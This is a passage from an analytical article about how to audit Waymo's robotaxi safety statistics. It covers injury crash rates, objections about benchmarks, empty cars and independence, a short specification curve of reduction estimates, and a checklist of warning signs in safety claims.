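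Injury crashes changed less than crashes overall. Waymo's injury crash rate in Los Angeles was 0.90 per million miles up to December 2025 and 0.82 in the first half of 2026, a difference well within what chance could produce. The article's count of 186 crashes for 2026 stops on 5 October, so it shouldn't be compared with the 219 for all of 2025. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 244.

### Objections and Waymo's replies

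Quartz (2026) reports three objections from critics: the cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, severe crashes are too rare to say much about, and too much of the evidence comes from the company. Waymo answers the first by taking its benchmarks from the same counties and weighting them towards the areas where its cars drive. The weighting raised the benchmark for injury crashes by 29% when Waymo introduced it in October 2024. That change alone would have turned a 73% reduction into 79%, so readers need to know whether the weighting is justified.

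Adjusting the human benchmark for where Waymo's taxis drive is probably right, because they spend more time in dense districts, where human drivers crash more. But the adjustment can't account for time of day, since the human mileage data are yearly averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark will be too low if Waymo does a larger share of its driving then than humans do, and too high if it does a smaller share.

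On independence, Waymo points to its journal papers and public crash data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles, sets out the method behind the hub. University of Michigan researcher Carol Flannagan said in Waymo's June post that consistent results across locations strengthen the conclusions. The insurance institute also judged the crashes itself, but it had to use Waymo's mileage figures, so its study doesn't independently check the denominator of the crash rate. California's new quarterly reports should allow that check for Los Angeles and San Francisco once the state publishes them.

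Empty cars are a more specific problem, because a Waymo without passengers has nobody inside to injure. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed. Of those crashes, 19% involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% when someone was on board. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. The reduction in injury crashes, counting possible injuries for both groups, would drop from 75% to 66%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%. This is a good reply because it uses an outcome that the objection doesn't affect.

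The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful person. Waymo says that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has reliable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare Waymo with either all drivers or careful ones. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury claims was 92% lower than that of all drivers and 90% lower than that of drivers in recent cars, so newer safety equipment doesn't explain much of the difference.

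More driving could cancel some of the benefit. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but this understates the increase required. At 18% of the human injury rate, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced.

Some harms won't appear in the hub whatever dates are chosen, because they aren't crashes. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. An auditor has to look for such incidents in other records and report them separately.

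### Publishing the range

A specification curve plots the results of every reasonable combination of analytical choices from lowest to highest, with marks showing which choices produced each result. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson proposed it so that readers could see whether a finding depends on one convenient analysis. A full curve for Waymo would need the downloadable files and could have hundreds of points, but the published figures are enough for a short version.

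| Choice | Reduction in injury crashes |
| --- | --- |
| Los Angeles only, no correction for unreported human crashes | 49% |
| Los Angeles only | 65% |
| All cities, no correction for unreported crashes or location | 66% |
| All cities except San Francisco | 73% |
| All cities, no correction for unreported crashes | 74% |
| All cities, no correction for location | 77% |
| Insurance institute, 2021 to 2024 | 81% |
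| Waymo's published figure | 82% |
| Second quarter of 2026, benchmark by subtraction | 83% |
| Second quarter of 2026, June benchmarks | 87% |
| San Francisco only | 90% |

(The rows without a location correction assume that it still raises the benchmark by 29%, as it did in 2024.)

The conclusion that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile holds for every choice of dates, city and benchmark, but the size of the advantage varies. Changing the dates moves the result by a few points, while changing the city and benchmark moves it by tens of points.

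The rows don't deserve equal weight, so averaging them would be a mistake. Leaving out the correction for unreported crashes is unfair to Waymo, because about a third of human injury crashes never reach the police. The 49% is therefore useful as a lower extreme rather than a competing estimate. Anyone who draws up a curve also has to decide which choices count as reasonable, ideally before seeing the results.

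### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Check |
| --- | --- |
| The period starts or ends on an unexplained date | Recompute from the start of the record and over all windows of the same length |
| Only a cumulative figure | Subtract the previous release to find the newest period |
| A count of incidents without exposure | Find the miles, users or attempts, and calculate a rate |
| A percentage without counts | Recover the counts and add a 95% interval |
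| A total of harms "avoided" | Ask what the system replaced, and compare rates instead |
| One average for many places or versions | Remove the largest contributor and recompute |
| The newest period looks best | Ask how many reports are late or unresolved |
| The incident rule or benchmark has changed | Apply the old and new versions to the same period |
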